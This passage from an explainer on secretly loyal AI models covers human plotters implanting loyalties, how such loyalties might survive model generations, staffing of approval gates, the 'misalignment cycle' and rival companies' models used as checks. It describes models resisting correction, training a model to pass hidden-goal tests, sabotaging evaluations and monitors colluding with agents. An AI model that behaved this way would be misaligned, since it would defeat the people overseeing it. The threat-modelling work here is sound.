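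Banerjee thinks the attacker would also have to teach the model to resist correction, since later legitimate training could otherwise erase the loyalty. That resistance might attract attention.

A longer chain of models also leaves investigators more evidence to find. In an August 2025 AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that a new test might expose an old loyalty five years later if someone had kept the weights. The training data may survive too. He suggested that, for most of a period of very rapid AI progress, a company considering such a plot might think it could get caught. One successful handover is weak evidence that a loyalty would survive a long series of them. To use invented rates, a loyalty with a 90% chance of reaching each new generation undiscovered would have a 59% chance of getting through five generations, and at 70% per generation the chance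 would fall to 17%.

It is also easier for a secretly loyal model to pass its loyalty to the company's next chatbot than to everything that chatbot helps build. Davidson told AXRP that an automated army would probably use hundreds of different AI systems in many kinds of equipment, and that a loyal model designing them would have to keep them all under its principal's control. Military contractors might review the designs with people or with less capable AI. He thought keeping control of all the systems might turn out to be too hard.

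### One person, several people or none

The minimum number in an automated company depends on who can instruct and reconfigure the agents, however many of them there are.

| Who controls the work | Minimum number |
|---|---|
| One executive directs the training agents, the monitors and the release | 1 |
| Different people control training, monitoring and release, and each would recognise a loyalty | 3 |
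| No person directs the change, and a misaligned model corrupts its successor for its own ends | 0, but the result is not a secret loyalty |

The hypothetical developer with four gates needed four plotters. Suppose AI agents now add the data, approve it and audit the model, and Emil, who approves the release, can rewrite the instructions of all three. The company still formally has four gates, but the plot now needs only one person. If an outside body controls the auditing agent and a person there would understand what it finds, the plot needs two.

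Davidson and his co-authors therefore recommend that different human teams keep control of different stages even after agents can do all the work. Davidson told AXRP that the people who shape a model's values in post-training would be best placed to implant a loyalty. Ideally for them, the team that tests for hidden goals would collude with them, but if they can read that team's test code, they can train the model to pass without the team's help. Keeping the test code from them means they would still have to get past the second team. This matters more with automation, because an agent could work through a large body of test code much faster than a person.

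A company in this position has a reason beyond the quality of the work to keep some jobs in human hands. An engineer who reviews training data may be slower than an agent and miss more mistakes, but the executive can't rewrite her instructions, and she can talk to a journalist. Anthropic has said it is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions as agents take on more research, but it has not said which ones, according to Pistillo and colleagues. To guard against secret loyalties, the first decisions to cover would be changes to the data and weights of the next main model and any weakening of the monitoring.

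Pistillo and colleagues' report is mainly about the case with no human plotter. They describe a "misalignment cycle", in which a model with unintended goals influences the training of its successor, sabotages the tests that would reveal this, and so passes the goals on to a more capable model. The technical process resembles the one Davidson and his co-authors describe, but nobody has asked for it, so Banerjee's monitoring of human instructions wouldn't detect it. The records from that monitoring could still help investigators work out afterwards whether anyone had ordered the change.

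Davidson expects implanted loyalties to become feasible before this kind of independent scheming. A scheming model has to work out on its own what tests it faces and when it is safe to act, whereas an implanter could have a vast number of AI systems study those tests and train the model to pass them. If he is right, developers will have to deal with human plotters first, though the experience with Hacker-Opus suggests that independent scheming may follow soon after.

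The possibility of misalignment might also deter a plotter, though only a cautious one. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, argued that an executive who built a secretly loyal model should worry that its real loyalty was to itself. Davidson replied that the executive might have good evidence that the model was safe, and would often have been willing to release it anyway. But he agreed that a plotter would want to spread the model through society faster than he otherwise would, and that a real fear of misalignment would make the plotter hesitate.

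### Rival companies' models as a check

An executive who fully controls his own company still doesn't control its competitors. Banerjee suggests that a government could give the same problem to Claude, Gemini and GPT and have each check the others' work. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson gave a military example in which one company's system operates a robot and another's can shut it down. Models from different developers could also audit each other for hidden loyalties.

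If two models from separate companies must agree before anything important happens, a plotter generally needs a knowing participant at each company, so the minimum rises from one to two even if neither company has any approval rules. This works because secret loyalties in different companies' models are normally unrelated, so a person who corrupts one company's model gains no influence over another's. Banerjee argues that accidental misalignment may be different because it is equally hard to prevent at every company, so every developer may fail at once.

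The check is less useful for narrow loyalties, because comparing answers reveals nothing until the activating condition occurs, and even then the models may differ for innocent reasons. An audit with access to the weights and training data would be stronger, but competitors have good reasons not to share either. The same reluctance to share limits the use of a rival's model as a monitor inside a company, where it would have access to the most valuable research. Pistillo and colleagues point out that if a company uses its own models instead, the monitors may share the agents' blind spots or collude with them.

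Cross-checking fails altogether if one actor compromises every company. A state could recruit someone at each of them, or a shared supplier of training data like Mercor might offer a single way into all of them. Cross-checking also fails if a government merges the leading companies into one project, which is one reason Forethought advises against a merger unless other dangers make it necessary.

Banerjee thinks the more likely failure is that one company pulls far ahead of the rest, which he expects will probably happen as AI research accelerates. Competitors' models might then be too weak to recognise a loyalty that the leader's systems had designed, leaving only the company under suspicion with models capable of a proper audit.
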